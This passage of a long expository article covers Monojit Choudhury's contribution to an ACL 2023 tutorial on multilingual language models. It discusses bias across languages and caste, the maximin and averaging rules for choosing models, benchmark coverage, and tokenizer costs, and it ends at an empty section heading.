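# Monojit Choudhury and the ACL 2023 tutorial on fair, performant and reliable multilingual language models

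## The tutorial and its case for alignment in many languages

On 9 July 2023, six Microsoft researchers gave a half-day tutorial on multilingual language models at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Toronto. The meeting is a leading conference on natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. One of them, Monojit Choudhury, spoke on responsible AI and treated stereotypes, rudeness and poor service in languages other than English as failures of AI alignment. Choudhury was then a principal applied scientist at Microsoft Turing, a group that builds large models. Choudhury's earlier work included research on text that mixes languages and tools for Gondi and Mundari, two Indian languages with few digital resources.

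The tutorial is documented in a printed proposal, *Everything you need to know about Multilingual LLMs* (2023) by Sitaram, Choudhury and colleagues, and in the slides that Patra, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) showed under the same title. According to the schedule on the slides, Barun Patra and Vishrav Chaudhary had forty minutes for data collection and training. Sunayana Sitaram had twenty for prompting (how to word a request to a model), and Kabir Ahuja had twenty for evaluation and the study of what goes on inside a model. After a break, Choudhury had thirty minutes for responsible AI and Kalika Bali had fifteen for work with language communities. The team kept ten minutes near the end for open research questions. Microsoft wrote on the event page, *ACL 2023 Multilingual Models Tutorial* (2023), that its motive was a "digital divide" that could shut large populations out of the new technology.

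A multilingual language model is a single model trained on text in many languages, often about a hundred. Its tokenizer is the program that splits text into the pieces the model reads, which are whole words or fragments of words. The average number of pieces per word is the tokenizer's fertility, and high fertility makes a language more expensive to process. In the main stage of training, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text, most of it English. It then goes through post-training, which is further training on instructions or human preferences that shapes how the model behaves.

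For a particular task, developers have usually needed labelled examples as well, and most languages have none. Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer gets around this by training the model for the task in one language, the pivot, which is nearly always English, and then using it in other languages without any task examples in them. Ahuja gave the example of mBERT, an early Google model for 104 languages. After training on an English task, it got 80.8% of the answers right in English, 73.4% in French, 67.8% in Chinese and 49.7% in Swahili. Transfer works, but it works worst for low-resource languages such as Swahili, which have little digital text or labelled data to train and test models on.

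Choudhury and Bali had helped to count the languages in that position three years earlier. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two standard catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, a stand-in for unlabelled text.

| Class | Name | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
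|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Konkani | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | English, Spanish | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

The tutorial opened with a version of this result in which 88% of the world's languages, with 1.2 billion speakers, are "untouched by the benefits of language technology". However, Joshi and colleagues give 1.0 billion speakers for class 0, and their 88% is a share of the roughly 2,500 languages they classified, out of more than 7,000 in the world. The languages they left out are unlikely to be better supplied, so the true share is probably higher.

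A deeper problem is that the classes measure data rather than benefit. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) objects that sorting by data alone "can be misleading" because it ignores whether platforms such as Facebook or models such as mBERT include a language. The boundaries between classes are also uncertain, since Bengali is in class 3 in the paper and class 4 in the team's own talk slides from the same year. Researchers still use the classes, and *Structural Silence* (2026) gives a plausible reason why the ranking of languages changes slowly: languages with more web text get better models, which attract users and research money, and these lead to further development.

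### From responsible AI to alignment

Sitaram and colleagues promised a part on "fairness, bias and toxicity" in their proposal. Choudhury introduced the term "AI alignment" in his slides, where he defined alignment research as the effort to steer AI systems "towards humans' intended goals, preferences, or ethical principles". By this definition, a misaligned system is competent at advancing some objectives, but not the intended ones.

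Choudhury then divided the harms of generative AI into several types. Content harm is biased, offensive or false output. Performance disparity occurs when a model works worse in some languages than in others. The corresponding demand is linguistic fairness, which requires performance to be equal across languages or "fair (by some definition of fairness)". The chart also lists privacy and copyright, which play little part in what follows. *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury, 2023), a survey Choudhury had just co-written, makes a similar distinction between representational harms, such as stereotypes, and allocational harms, the unequal distribution of resources and opportunities. It counts poor service in low-resource languages as an allocational harm.

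Content harm fits the definition of alignment easily, because a model that writes fluent, insulting Hindi is competent at the wrong thing. Performance disparity is harder to classify, since a model that writes bad Swahili is not competent, and it counts as misaligned only if its makers intended it to serve Swahili speakers, or ought to have. Treating the disparity as an alignment problem therefore requires a prior claim of justice about whom the model is for.

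Choudhury gave four reasons, of unequal strength, why alignment in many languages needs separate treatment. Languages differ in grammar and resources; cultures differ in what they find acceptable; someone must decide how to share good performance among languages; and the debate on responsible AI focuses too much on the West and on English.

### Grammar and gender bias

A researcher can test an English model for gender bias by replacing "he" with "she" in a sentence and comparing what the model writes next. The swap works because English marks gender on the pronoun. Hindi marks it by agreement, so changing the person's gender also changes the verb. Malay does not mark it at all, so there is nothing to swap. Choudhury asked the audience how they would balance training data for gender in the three languages, and added that grammatical gender marking does not correlate with whether a text or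 a society is biased.

Later researchers ran into this problem. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated 362 English test items into seven languages and had to discard 37 of the 2,534 translations whose stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions had become identical, mostly because there was no gendered pronoun. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, had the opposite problem in Spanish, where the ending of *ingeniera* (a female engineer) reveals the answer. Sun therefore blanked out the person and the occupation together. Careful designers can work around these problems. The more serious question is whether fixing bias in English also fixes it in other languages.

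Here the tutorial relied on a study by two of its presenters and a colleague, *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings* (Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram, 2023). The researchers translated fourteen sentence templates of the type "{PERSON} likes to {BLANK}" into Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi, and native speakers corrected the translations. They then put men's and women's names in the first slot and let a model fill the second. The bias score is the share of fillings with a gendered association, from 0 (no bias) to 1 (complete bias).

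They tried to reduce gender bias with counterfactual data augmentation. They selected 20,000 Wikipedia sentences with Indian subject matter, swapped the gendered words and names, translated the results into the six languages, and trained the models further on this balanced text. The scores below are for XLM-R, a widely used multilingual model.

| Balanced text used | English | Hindi | Average of six Indian languages |
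|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| English only | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| The tested language only | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| The tested language and English | – | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| All six Indian languages | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Debiasing with English text reduced bias by 0.17 in English and by an average of 0.04 in the Indian languages, with no change in Hindi. The presenters generalized this result on their slides, writing that bias mitigation, unlike task performance, does not transfer zero-shot.

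That claim is a little too strong. Text in the tested language alone did no better on average than English text, so using a foreign language cannot be the whole problem. Vashishtha and colleagues suspect that they had too little text in each Indian language. The arrangements that worked best also used more text, so it is hard to tell whether related languages "aid each other", in the slides' words, or whether more data helps regardless of language. Ramesh and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which debiasing a model in English did carry over to Chinese. The Indian results support a more modest claim, that a method that works well in English can work poorly in another language and has to be measured there to find out.

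XLM-R is old and small by present standards, but Sun's measurements of November 2026 suggest that larger models still have the problem. Sun collected 12,000 Reddit posts, 3,000 each in English, Spanish, French and German, and had six models choose ten times per post between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped wording. The score is 0 when a model splits its choices evenly and 1 when it always chooses the same way. The three stronger models, all commercial (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro), averaged 0.217, and three small open models averaged 0.367, but all six had their lowest average in English. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.18 in English and 0.24 in German.

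This does not prove that commercial models are more prejudiced in German, because coin flips would score about 0.246 on this measure and nearly all the commercial averages are lower. The score also does not reflect direction, so ten choices against the stereotype count as much as ten in favour of it.

Kumar found what looks like the reverse. In ten open models of 7 to 11 billion parameters, the average lean towards the stereotype was strongest in English and weaker in all seven other languages, with Hindi and Swahili close to neutral. But individual Hindi items scored as far from neutral as the English ones, and rewording an item within Hindi hardly changed its score (a correlation of 0.84), so the near-neutral average does not show that the models are fairer in Hindi. An item's English score predicted its translated score only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23, against 0.48 when Kumar merely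 reworded the English. The models have different preferences in Hindi, which cancel out in an average over questions written for English.

This supports Choudhury's linguistic reason better than anything on the slides, because it means a good average on a translated test cannot show that the problem is gone. Neither Sun nor Kumar tested a model released in 2026, so the newest systems may have narrowed the gap, but for most languages there would be no way to tell. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers only four languages because so few bias datasets exist outside English, and *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that attempts at mitigation are even scarcer.

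### Politeness, stereotypes and the trouble with "culture"

Hindi has three words for "you": the respectful *aap*, the familiar *tum* and the intimate or contemptuous *tu*. English uses "you" for all three, so a model translating into Hindi has to infer the relationship between the speakers. Choudhury showed some of ChatGPT's translations. "Can you please pass me the book?" came out with *aap*, "Pass me the book" with the verb form that goes with *tum*, and "Dude, pass me the book" with the verb form that goes with *tu*. These are sensible readings of the English. "You are beautiful" came out with *tum*, which suits a friend but might offend an elder. These few examples can't measure how often ChatGPT chooses well, but they show that the choice depends on social rules, since all three pronouns are grammatical.

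The larger piece of evidence concerns stereotypes. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) is an American test of 1,508 sentence pairs in which only the social group changes, as in "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". A model counts as biased if it rates the stereotyped sentence as more probable in well over half the pairs. In *French CrowS-Pairs*, Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022) translated the test but dropped 41 pairs, 17 as untranslatable and 24 as too bound to American culture. The French have no stereotype about policemen and doughnuts, for example. Many other pairs needed a local equivalent, so Mexicans who love to cook tacos became Moroccans who love to make couscous. Names had to be changed in 361 pairs. Grammar was again a problem, because French adjectives agree with their nouns, so changing women to men alters two words instead of one.

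Choudhury presented this under the question of why translation does not work for such tests. Strictly, translation did work for 97% of the pairs, but not always word for word. Névéol and colleagues altered or dropped 670 pairs, though up to 150 of those changes fixed faults in the English original.

The more telling comparison uses 210 new pairs that the team built from stereotypes contributed by French volunteers. mBERT preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57.1% of these pairs, against 50.2% of the translated ones, where 50% means no bias. With only 210 pairs, though, a difference of seven points is barely beyond chance, and two of the three French-only models showed a clear gap in the other direction. The stronger argument for locally written tests is that they include stereotypes an American would probably not have thought of, such as those about French regions and accents.

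The slides state that culture and language are "strongly correlated", and much of the argument treats one as a stand-in for the other, but people who share a language may not share a culture. French, for example, is spoken in Senegal as well as France. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that a language represents its dominant culture, and uses the same example to acknowledge the weakness of that assumption. Choudhury's later work addressed the problem directly. For *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 papers, Choudhury and colleagues found that 37 used region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) calls such proxies "partial windows", useful but not to be confused with culture itself.

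Sun's data suggest that a single score for a language can hide large differences within it. Posts from Australian forums scored 0.059 higher than posts from Canadian ones, while the widest gap between any two of the four languages was 0.069. The forums differ in topic as well as country, so the gap between them does not measure national culture. Even so, a developer who tests "English" only once would miss a difference almost as large as that between English and German. The objection is right about the slide, but the cultural reason for alignment in many languages still holds in a more demanding form, because models should be aligned with communities, and there are more communities than languages.

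Choudhury's third reason, distributive justice, is about who gets good performance. Choudhury proposed the maximin rule, which selects the model with the highest performance in its worst language. Performance can also differ between groups who speak the same language. In *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022) had 240 people fill gaps in matching sentences in four languages and checked how often a model's first guess agreed with theirs. XLM-R agreed slightly more often in German (18.2%) than in English (17.0%). Yet the spread between groups of speakers (men and women, native and non-native) was 4.4 points in German and 1.8 in English. With 100 sentences per language the numbers are rough, but they suggest that a model can do equally well in two languages and still treat the speakers of one of them less equally.

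### Caste, plural values and biased models

Choudhury's last of four reasons was that research on bias deals mostly with gender, sexual orientation, religion and ethnicity, and seldom with caste, the hereditary ranking of social groups in South Asia. CrowS-Pairs, for example, covers nine categories of bias, but not caste. The omission matters because, as Vashishtha and colleagues point out, most Indian surnames reveal a person's caste, religion and culture. A model that sorts job applications could therefore disadvantage people by surname while passing every test for gender and race. A single Indian test would not be enough, since Ramesh and colleagues note that caste groups in India and Nepal differ in how they are represented and in what people call them. They similarly note that training data hardly cover gender identities with local names and histories, such as the Aravanis of India and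 the Māhūs of Hawaii.

Choudhury then turned from missing categories to differing values. The slides contrasted the secular and self-expressive values that dominate the Western discussion with traditional and community-based ones, and included a map from the World Values Survey, an international poll of people's beliefs. The heading was "value pluralism", the view that there are several basic values, that they can conflict, and that no single ranking of them is correct. If that is right, the talk's opening definition of alignment is incomplete, because it refers to "humans'" ethical principles as though there were one set.

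Ramesh and colleagues call for "shared value systems" that take diverse cultures into account. Some favor confining each model to the languages and cultural setting it was built for, but Ramesh and colleagues consider this impractical because there are so many cultures and many people live among several. They do not explain how to arrive at shared values, which is difficult in cases such as caste. Listing caste as a form of bias implies that people deserve equal treatment whatever their birth, but this conflicts with some traditional values in the very communities a model is supposed to respect. A developer cannot both defer to every community and protect people from discrimination inside it, and the tutorial offers no rule for choosing.

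The tutorial does suggest where to make the choice. Developers can filter the data or add counterfactuals to it; change the model by fine-tuning or training on human feedback; or work at the level of the application, through prompting and checks on inputs and outputs. The tutorial also claims that filtering policies depend on the application and its context of use, and that "Generic Models (with biases) are useful". This position is defensible, because a tool that removes caste insults from a forum needs a model that has learned those insults, and a word that is harmless in one setting may be hurtful in another. A model filtered to a single standard would impose that standard on everyone who uses it or builds on it.

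The drawback is that whoever builds the application must do the filtering, and builders working in low-resource languages have the fewest tools for it. The tutorial's own evidence here is discouraging. Besides retraining, Vashishtha and colleagues tried self-debiasing, which leaves the model unchanged. A prompt encourages the model to discriminate, and the method then suppresses the words that the prompt made more likely. It relies on the knowledge of bias that a generic model retains. Earlier work had found it the strongest technique available in English. In the six Indian languages, however, it raised XLM-R's average bias score from 0.89 to 0.90 with an English prompt and to 0.91 with a prompt in the language concerned. For IndicBERT, a model built for Indian languages, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.90 and 0.89 respectively.

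## Fair performance when a model serves languages unequally

Suppose a researcher compares two multilingual models on XNLI, a test in 15 languages of whether one sentence follows from another. Model A does better in ten languages, model B in three, and they tie in the other two. Which model is the better choice depends on how far ahead B is in its three languages, and perhaps on which languages they are. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, call this the multilingual model selection problem, and Choudhury used it in Toronto to explain what linguistic fairness might require. Researchers usually chose by comparing averages, and Choudhury and Deshpande found none who gave a formal reason for doing so.

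### Four ways of being better

The choice is easy when one model Pareto-dominates another, meaning that it does at least as well in every language and better in at least one, as XLM-R did against an earlier model, Unicoder, on XNLI. But neither A nor B dominates the other, and Choudhury and Deshpande thought it unlikely that any model would soon dominate the rest across languages and tasks. A developer therefore needs another rule, and some invented scores show how the candidate rules differ.

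| Model | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 85 | 30 | 68.3 | 30 |
| Q | 70 | 70 | 60 | 66.7 | 60 |
| R | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 50 |

Q dominates R, but neither P nor Q dominates the other. P has the best average. Q wins under the maximin rule, under which the model with the highest worst score is best. If two models tie, the developer compares their second-worst scores, and so on. Only R is equally accurate in all three languages, though no speaker of any of them would want it.

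That last result is the problem with using equality to choose a model. Rust and Søgaard (2023), in *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, define linguistic fairness as identical performance in every language and wrongly credit the notion to Choudhury and Deshpande. Choudhury and Deshpande accept equal accuracy as a long-term goal, but they warn that insisting on it now could mean picking a worse model overall. Rust and Søgaard also note that a model producing random output satisfies their definition. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Assessing Multilingual Fairness in Pre-trained Multimodal Representations*, consider equal accuracy for all languages impossible in practice, and they measure the size of the gap instead.

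A different problem with averages is that they depend on how much weight each language gets. A developer could weight languages by their number of speakers, for example, or by the reliability of their tests. Under an assumption about blending models, discussed below, every model that no other model dominates has the highest average for some choice of weights. Developers therefore can't use the average to choose between these models until someone justifies the weights. Choudhury and Deshpande had not come across any study that used unequal weights, "presumably because weights are difficult to determine and justify".

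### The argument for maximin

Choudhury and Deshpande derive the maximin rule from four assumptions, using a theorem that the economists Peter Hammond and Steven Strasnick published in 1976. The assumptions are much stronger than they look.

The first is Pareto efficiency: a model that dominates another is better. Hardly anyone will object to that.

The second is the "least difference" principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. If models A and B have the same scores in all but two languages, and B's scores in those two both lie between A's, then B is better because the gap is narrower. The principle places no limit on how much one language can lose to narrow the gap. If A scores 20 and 90 while B scores 21 and 22, B is better, although one language has gained a point and the other has lost 68. The losses can also spread to more languages. A move from scores of 20, 90 and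 90 to 20.5, 22 and 90 counts as an improvement, and so does a further move to 21, 22 and 22. Repeating such steps can justify large losses in any number of languages for a tiny gain in the worst one. Somebody who only wants smaller gaps when other things are equal has no reason to accept a principle this strong.

The third assumption is that preferences between models are "well-behaved". Swapping the names of the languages must not matter, so no language counts for more than another. And if a new marking scheme applies the same increasing function to every score, the order of the models must stay the same. Averages fail this second condition, so they are ruled out before fairness is considered. Scores of 20% and 90% have a higher average than scores of 50% and 58% (55 against 54), but after taking the square root of each share the order reverses (0.70 against 0.73). Ranking models by their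 worst score meets the condition, because an increasing function never changes which of two scores is lower. Choudhury and Deshpande's reason for the condition is that a change in testing which affects all accuracies similarly should not affect the ranking. That is reasonable if the marking scheme is arbitrary, but the condition also ignores the size of gains and losses, and anyone who thinks that losing thirty points is worse than losing one will reject it.

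The fourth assumption is that the set of available models is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two members. A developer could blend two models by sending a random half of all requests to each, and would get scores halfway between theirs. If one model scores 90 and 30 in two languages and the other scores 30 and 90, the blend has an expected score of 60 in both, which beats either model under maximin. But a developer who can run both models can also check the language of each request and send it to the stronger model, scoring 90 in both languages. So where blending is feasible, there is often a better option, and where the developer can deploy only one model, the assumption is false.

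Convexity matters mainly for a second result, which is meant to reassure people who prefer averages. Write *a* for a model's list of scores on a task, with *a<sub>j</sub>* the score in language *j*, and *w* for a list of weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Then

$$\max_a \min_j a_j \;=\; \max_a \min_w \sum_j w_j a_j \;=\; \min_w \max_a \sum_j w_j a_j$$

The first equality holds because the least favourable weights for any model put all the weight on its worst language, so its lowest possible average is its worst score. The second equality is the minimax theorem. When the set of choices is convex, the result is the same whether an adversary picks the weights before or after seeing the model. The maximin model is therefore also a best choice for someone who maximises the average but assumes the least favourable weights.

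Choudhury and Deshpande consider that fear "very realistic" because the resources of languages and the usefulness of tasks change over time. But developers rarely know so little about future use that they must prepare for every user speaking the one language their model handles worst. Choudhury and Deshpande allow for this by letting the developer restrict the weights to a plausible range. If no language will ever account for more than a fifth of use, for example, the worst case is the average of the five lowest scores, and a cautious developer should maximise that average rather than the lowest score alone. Uncertainty about future users is therefore a good reason to consider the lowest scores, but it supports maximin itself only when the uncertainty is nearly total.

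### Two cases from one table

Choudhury and Deshpande applied the rule to results from *XTREME* (2020), a benchmark of nine tasks in 40 languages that mostly measures zero-shot transfer from English. Two of the tasks show where the rule works best and worst. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and named-entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations. Besides mBERT and XLM-R, the table covers XLM, an older model related to XLM-R, and MMTE, which is part of a translation system.

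| Model | Part of speech: average | Part of speech: worst | Named entities: average | Named entities: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 70.3 | 41.7 | 62.2 | 3.6 |
| XLM | 70.1 | 20.5 | 61.2 | 0.3 |
| XLM-R | 72.6 | 15.9 | 65.4 | 1.3 |
| MMTE | 72.3 | 43.1 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

XLM-R has the best average on both tasks, and maximin selects MMTE on both. This choice works very well in part-of-speech tagging, where the worst score rises by 27.2 points and the average falls by 0.3. (Another version of *XTREME* gives the two averages as 73.8 and 73.5, which is the same difference.)

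In named-entity recognition, the same rule selects MMTE over XLM-R, which raises the worst score from 1.3 to 3.9 but lowers the average by 7.1 points. Both worst scores are too low for the tool to be useful, so speakers of the worst-served language gain nothing in practice. MMTE also scores higher than XLM-R in four other languages, including Malay and Japanese, but lower in the remaining 35. Maximin does not distinguish between these cases because it ignores how much other languages lose.

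Choudhury and Deshpande's practical advice includes a better rule than pure maximin, although the tutorial's slides left it out. They suggest that researchers who favour averages choose the model with the best average and use maximin only when the averages are equal or "sufficiently close". With any sensible threshold, this rule correctly selects MMTE for part-of-speech tagging and XLM-R for named entities, whereas pure maximin does not get both right. Choudhury and Deshpande do not say how close the averages must be, and a developer would have to fix the threshold in advance to avoid choosing it to favour a particular model.

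The two rules often agree. On the XGLUE benchmark, Unicoder had the best average on seven of the nine tabulated tasks, and the highest minimum score on seven as well. The rules disagreed more over the choice of pivot language. When XGLUE's creators compared pivots for XNLI, Spanish, Greek and Turkish were best on average, but Swahili was best by the maximin rule. Swahili was also the language in which most of the resulting models did worst. A team with money to label examples in one language would therefore choose a different language under each rule.

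### Trouble at the bottom of the table

Maximin compares models by their worst score, so an unreliable score in one language can change which model it selects. All four models have their lowest named-entity score in Thai, and there are signs that the test is at fault. XLM-R scores 77.4 in Thai on XNLI and 74.2 on a question-answering test, so it can evidently handle the language, and the named-entity labels were produced automatically. Without Thai, the worst scores are 29.0 for mBERT, 28.9 for MMTE and 23.2 for XLM-R, so maximin selects mBERT by a tenth of a point.

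Choudhury and Deshpande anticipated this. They advise examining languages with very high or low scores before applying any rule, and leaving them out if, for example, the test set is unreliable. The advice is sound but risky, because the languages with very low scores are the ones the rule is meant to protect. A developer who drops Thai should be able to show a defect in the Thai test, not just a low score.

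Even sound tests may not be comparable across languages. *XTREME* cautions that for four of its tasks, including both of those above, the test sets differ between languages and the scores "are not directly comparable". One of the four is a question-answering test on which mBERT, trained on English examples, scored 58.8 in Korean and 62.2 in Arabic. The lower score shows that the model is worse in Korean only if the two tests are equally hard. Training it on examples in the language concerned raised the Korean score only to 59.0, but the Arabic score to 80.5, so relying on English examples hurt performance more in Arabic, even though the Korean score was lower.

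Translating one test into every language helps, but it introduces the distortions that Choudhury had warned about in tests of bias. Wang and colleagues showed how much translation can matter when they had a model match captions to photographs in English and German. The gap in accuracy between the two languages was 4.8 points when the German captions were translated from English, and 22.9 points when German speakers had written captions for the same kind of photographs. Averages have this problem too, because they treat a point in one language as equal to a point in another. Pareto dominance avoids it by comparing two models only within the same language, which is a good reason to check for dominance first.

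Most languages have no score. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, found that the established tests of inference and question answering covered at most 15 and 17 languages respectively. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), which tests models in Latvian and in Giriama, a language of Kenya, reports that research still focuses on a few widely spoken languages. So the "worst" score is only the worst among tested languages, and a developer can raise it by testing fewer. Counting every untested language as zero does not help, because all models then have the same zeros and the scores on tested languages break the tie. Choudhury and Deshpande reply that developers have to choose between models now, with whatever knowledge they have. That is true, but it defends maximin only for choosing among tested models, and a model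 chosen this way may still be bad for most of the world's languages. Estimated scores could fill some gaps, and *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) proposes using translation quality as a general stand-in.

### Counting speakers

Maximin gives a language with ten thousand speakers the same standing as one with five hundred million. Blasi and colleagues use an explicit parameter, τ, to set how much the number of speakers matters. For each language, they multiply a technology's "utility" by the language's share of world demand. Utility is performance as a share of the best possible, and demand is proportional to the number of speakers raised to the power τ, which lies between 0 and 1. Every speaker counts equally when τ is 1, and every language counts equally when τ is 0. The sum over all languages runs from 0, when nobody benefits, to 1, when every language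 has perfect technology.

The value of τ determines where improvement would do the most good. When demand is measured by number of speakers, the priorities are Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish and other large languages that are mostly well served already. An intermediate value favours widely spoken but neglected languages, such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Near τ = 0, the priorities are small and often endangered languages, such as Itelmen, North Sami and Warlpiri. Most of the technologies examined also looked much better when assessed by speakers rather than by languages.

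This is a weighted average, so a gain for a large language can still outweigh a loss for a small one. But it makes people debate the choice of τ openly, and intermediate values seem closer to what most advocates of linguistic fairness want than either extreme. In practice, researchers distribute their work differently. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers on it better than the number of speakers did.

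Choudhury and Deshpande had already answered the objection about speakers with the idea of "language as an entity". They treat each language, with its own vocabulary, grammar and resources, as a recipient of justice, whereas in ethics and economics the recipients are people or groups of people. They concede that usefulness to speakers is the true measure of a technology, and that a predictive keyboard may be far more useful to some speakers than a part-of-speech tagger. But they say that treating a language as its users cannot work in practice, because benchmarks do not measure usefulness.

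This accurately describes how researchers evaluate models, but it is a weak reason for applying Rawls to languages. A bad model harms the people who need it, not the grammar and vocabulary of their language. Speakers of the same language don't all get the same service either. Blasi and colleagues found that question answering was about 10% less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya. If people's needs are hard to measure, researchers should measure them better or ask people what they need.

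### What three communities asked for

Kalika Bali's part of the tutorial was about doing exactly that. Bali described work with three language communities in India:

| Language | Speakers | What people asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Gondi | 2.3 million | Access to information available in Hindi; books for their children |
| Mundari | about 1 million | Digital resources for teaching and learning the language |
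| Idu Mishmi | 11,000–17,000 | A digital dictionary, a keyboard, a children's book |

None of the three is among *XTREME*'s 40 languages, so no rule applied to that table could have taken them into account. More importantly, only the first Gondi request, for information from Hindi, matches a standard benchmark task, which is translation. Raising a model's worst score on named entities, for example, would not meet a request for a keyboard. The requests come from three communities in one country, and Patra and colleagues do not report on the slides how many people Bali's team consulted or how. Even so, the requests show that a ranking by benchmark scores can miss what speakers want most.

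The Gondi project responded by building a dictionary and an app for distributing content, which people could use immediately, while collecting data for the longer-term goal of machine translation. According to the slides, the early products also earned trust, because they showed the community what the technologists could do. Gondi speakers then helped to evaluate the translation model, so they could see it improve and see where it would keep failing. For instance, it handled differences between dialects poorly, which a single score for "Gondi" would have hidden.

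Under the heading of distributive justice, the tutorial asked how to select models and how to invest resources. Maximin is at least a candidate answer to the first question. It is a poor guide to the second because it directs effort to whichever tested language has the lowest score, whatever its speakers need. Even a demand-weighted sum like that of Blasi and colleagues would not show that the Idu Mishmi had asked for a keyboard. It would give Gondi at least 135 times the weight of Idu Mishmi at τ = 1, and about 12 times at τ = 0.5.

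### What the leaderboards report

All of these rules require a model's score in each language, except the average when it is already given. Choudhury and Deshpande therefore recommended new leaderboards that would rank models by several principles of fairness, including maximin. The leaderboard they had in mind, which Google Research runs for *XTREME*, still lacked such a ranking in April 2025. It gave each model an overall score and a score for each of four groups of tasks, but no scores by language, so readers could not work out a model's lowest score across languages.

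Other publishers have given more detail. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o listed scores for English and five African languages, with about 500 questions in each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, scored 80.3 in English and 6.1 in Amharic, while GPT-4o mini scored 93.9 in English and 42.7 in Amharic. An average over the six languages would have hidden how large the gap was and how fast it was closing.

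A more recent example is Wizwand's *Multilingual Language Understanding on MMLU ProX-Lite*, a web page that collects results on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. It has a column for each of ten languages and one for the average, but none for the lowest score. In October 2025 gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, averaged 76.8 with a translator on every question. Its scores ranged from 74.4 in Swahili to 78.6 in Spanish. The translator partly explains this narrow range. Without it, the model scored 73.9 in Korean instead of 76.3, and 74.1 in Arabic instead of 77.8.

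With a spread of only 4.2 points, the choice between maximin and the average would rarely matter. But all ten languages have many millions of speakers, and Amharic is not among them. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, report that a large gap in both capability and safety remains for many languages outside a small, globally dominant group. Those languages need a score of any kind more urgently than a choice between maximin and the average.

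## Evaluation and reliability across languages

For most languages no such score exists, and Kabir Ahuja's part of the tutorial was largely about what to do in that case. A developer planning a service in Hausa, for example, would want to know how accurate a model is in Hausa, how to estimate that accuracy if nobody has written a Hausa test, and how far to trust an answer the model gives with 90% confidence. A model's accuracy does not show whether its confidence is justified, so the two need separate evaluation. Choudhury co-wrote the main studies of estimation and confidence that Ahuja presented.

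### Few tests, many of them translated

Tests are easier to build in languages where the material already exists, because otherwise people have to write or translate every item, and someone fluent has to check the answers. One benchmark consists of Amazon product reviews and covers six languages, all with plenty of data. XNLI covers 15 because translators manually translated its English sentences into 14 other languages. By comparison, mBERT and XLM-R each support about a hundred languages. On the slides, Patra and colleagues note that most benchmarks cover only a handful of languages, typically Indo-European ones, and that most of the languages covered are in class 3 or above in the classification of Joshi and colleagues.

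Translation is a quick way to add a language, but translated tests miss cultural context, as the tests of bias showed. According to the slides, such tests also consist of "translationese", the slightly unnatural style of text that follows its source too closely. A model might handle Hindi of this kind well and still struggle with what Hindi speakers type. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which translated benchmarks kept English-centred assumptions and could change the ranking of models. A developer who trusts a translated test may therefore pick the wrong model.

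### What it costs to split words

Some of the inequality between languages comes from the tokenizer. Ahuja illustrated fertility, the average number of pieces per word, with three invented words, AAB, ABA and AAA. A tokenizer whose vocabulary contains A, B and AA splits them into AA+B, A+B+A and AA+A, which is 7 pieces for 3 words, or a fertility of 2.33. A tokenizer built mostly from English text keeps many English words whole but splits words in other languages into fragments.

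Companies that sell access to large models usually charge by the piece, so prompting them in low-resource languages "can be much more expensive", according to the slides. Fertility only roughly indicates the cost, because a single Turkish word can express what takes several words in English. A fairer comparison is the number of pieces needed for the same message.

The effect on accuracy is harder to isolate. In *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models*, Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2022) examined fertility and the share of words that the tokenizer splits at all. In their main analysis of XLM-R, fertility received no weight, but the share of split words mattered for tasks such as tagging each word or finding an answer in a passage. For mBERT, fertility mattered more. Because the two measures overlap, these results do not show that either is harmless.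 XLM-R also did worse than mBERT at tagging Chinese and Japanese, where its tokenizer is much worse. This suggests that splitting words hurts most when the model has to make a decision about each word.

### Small models against large ones

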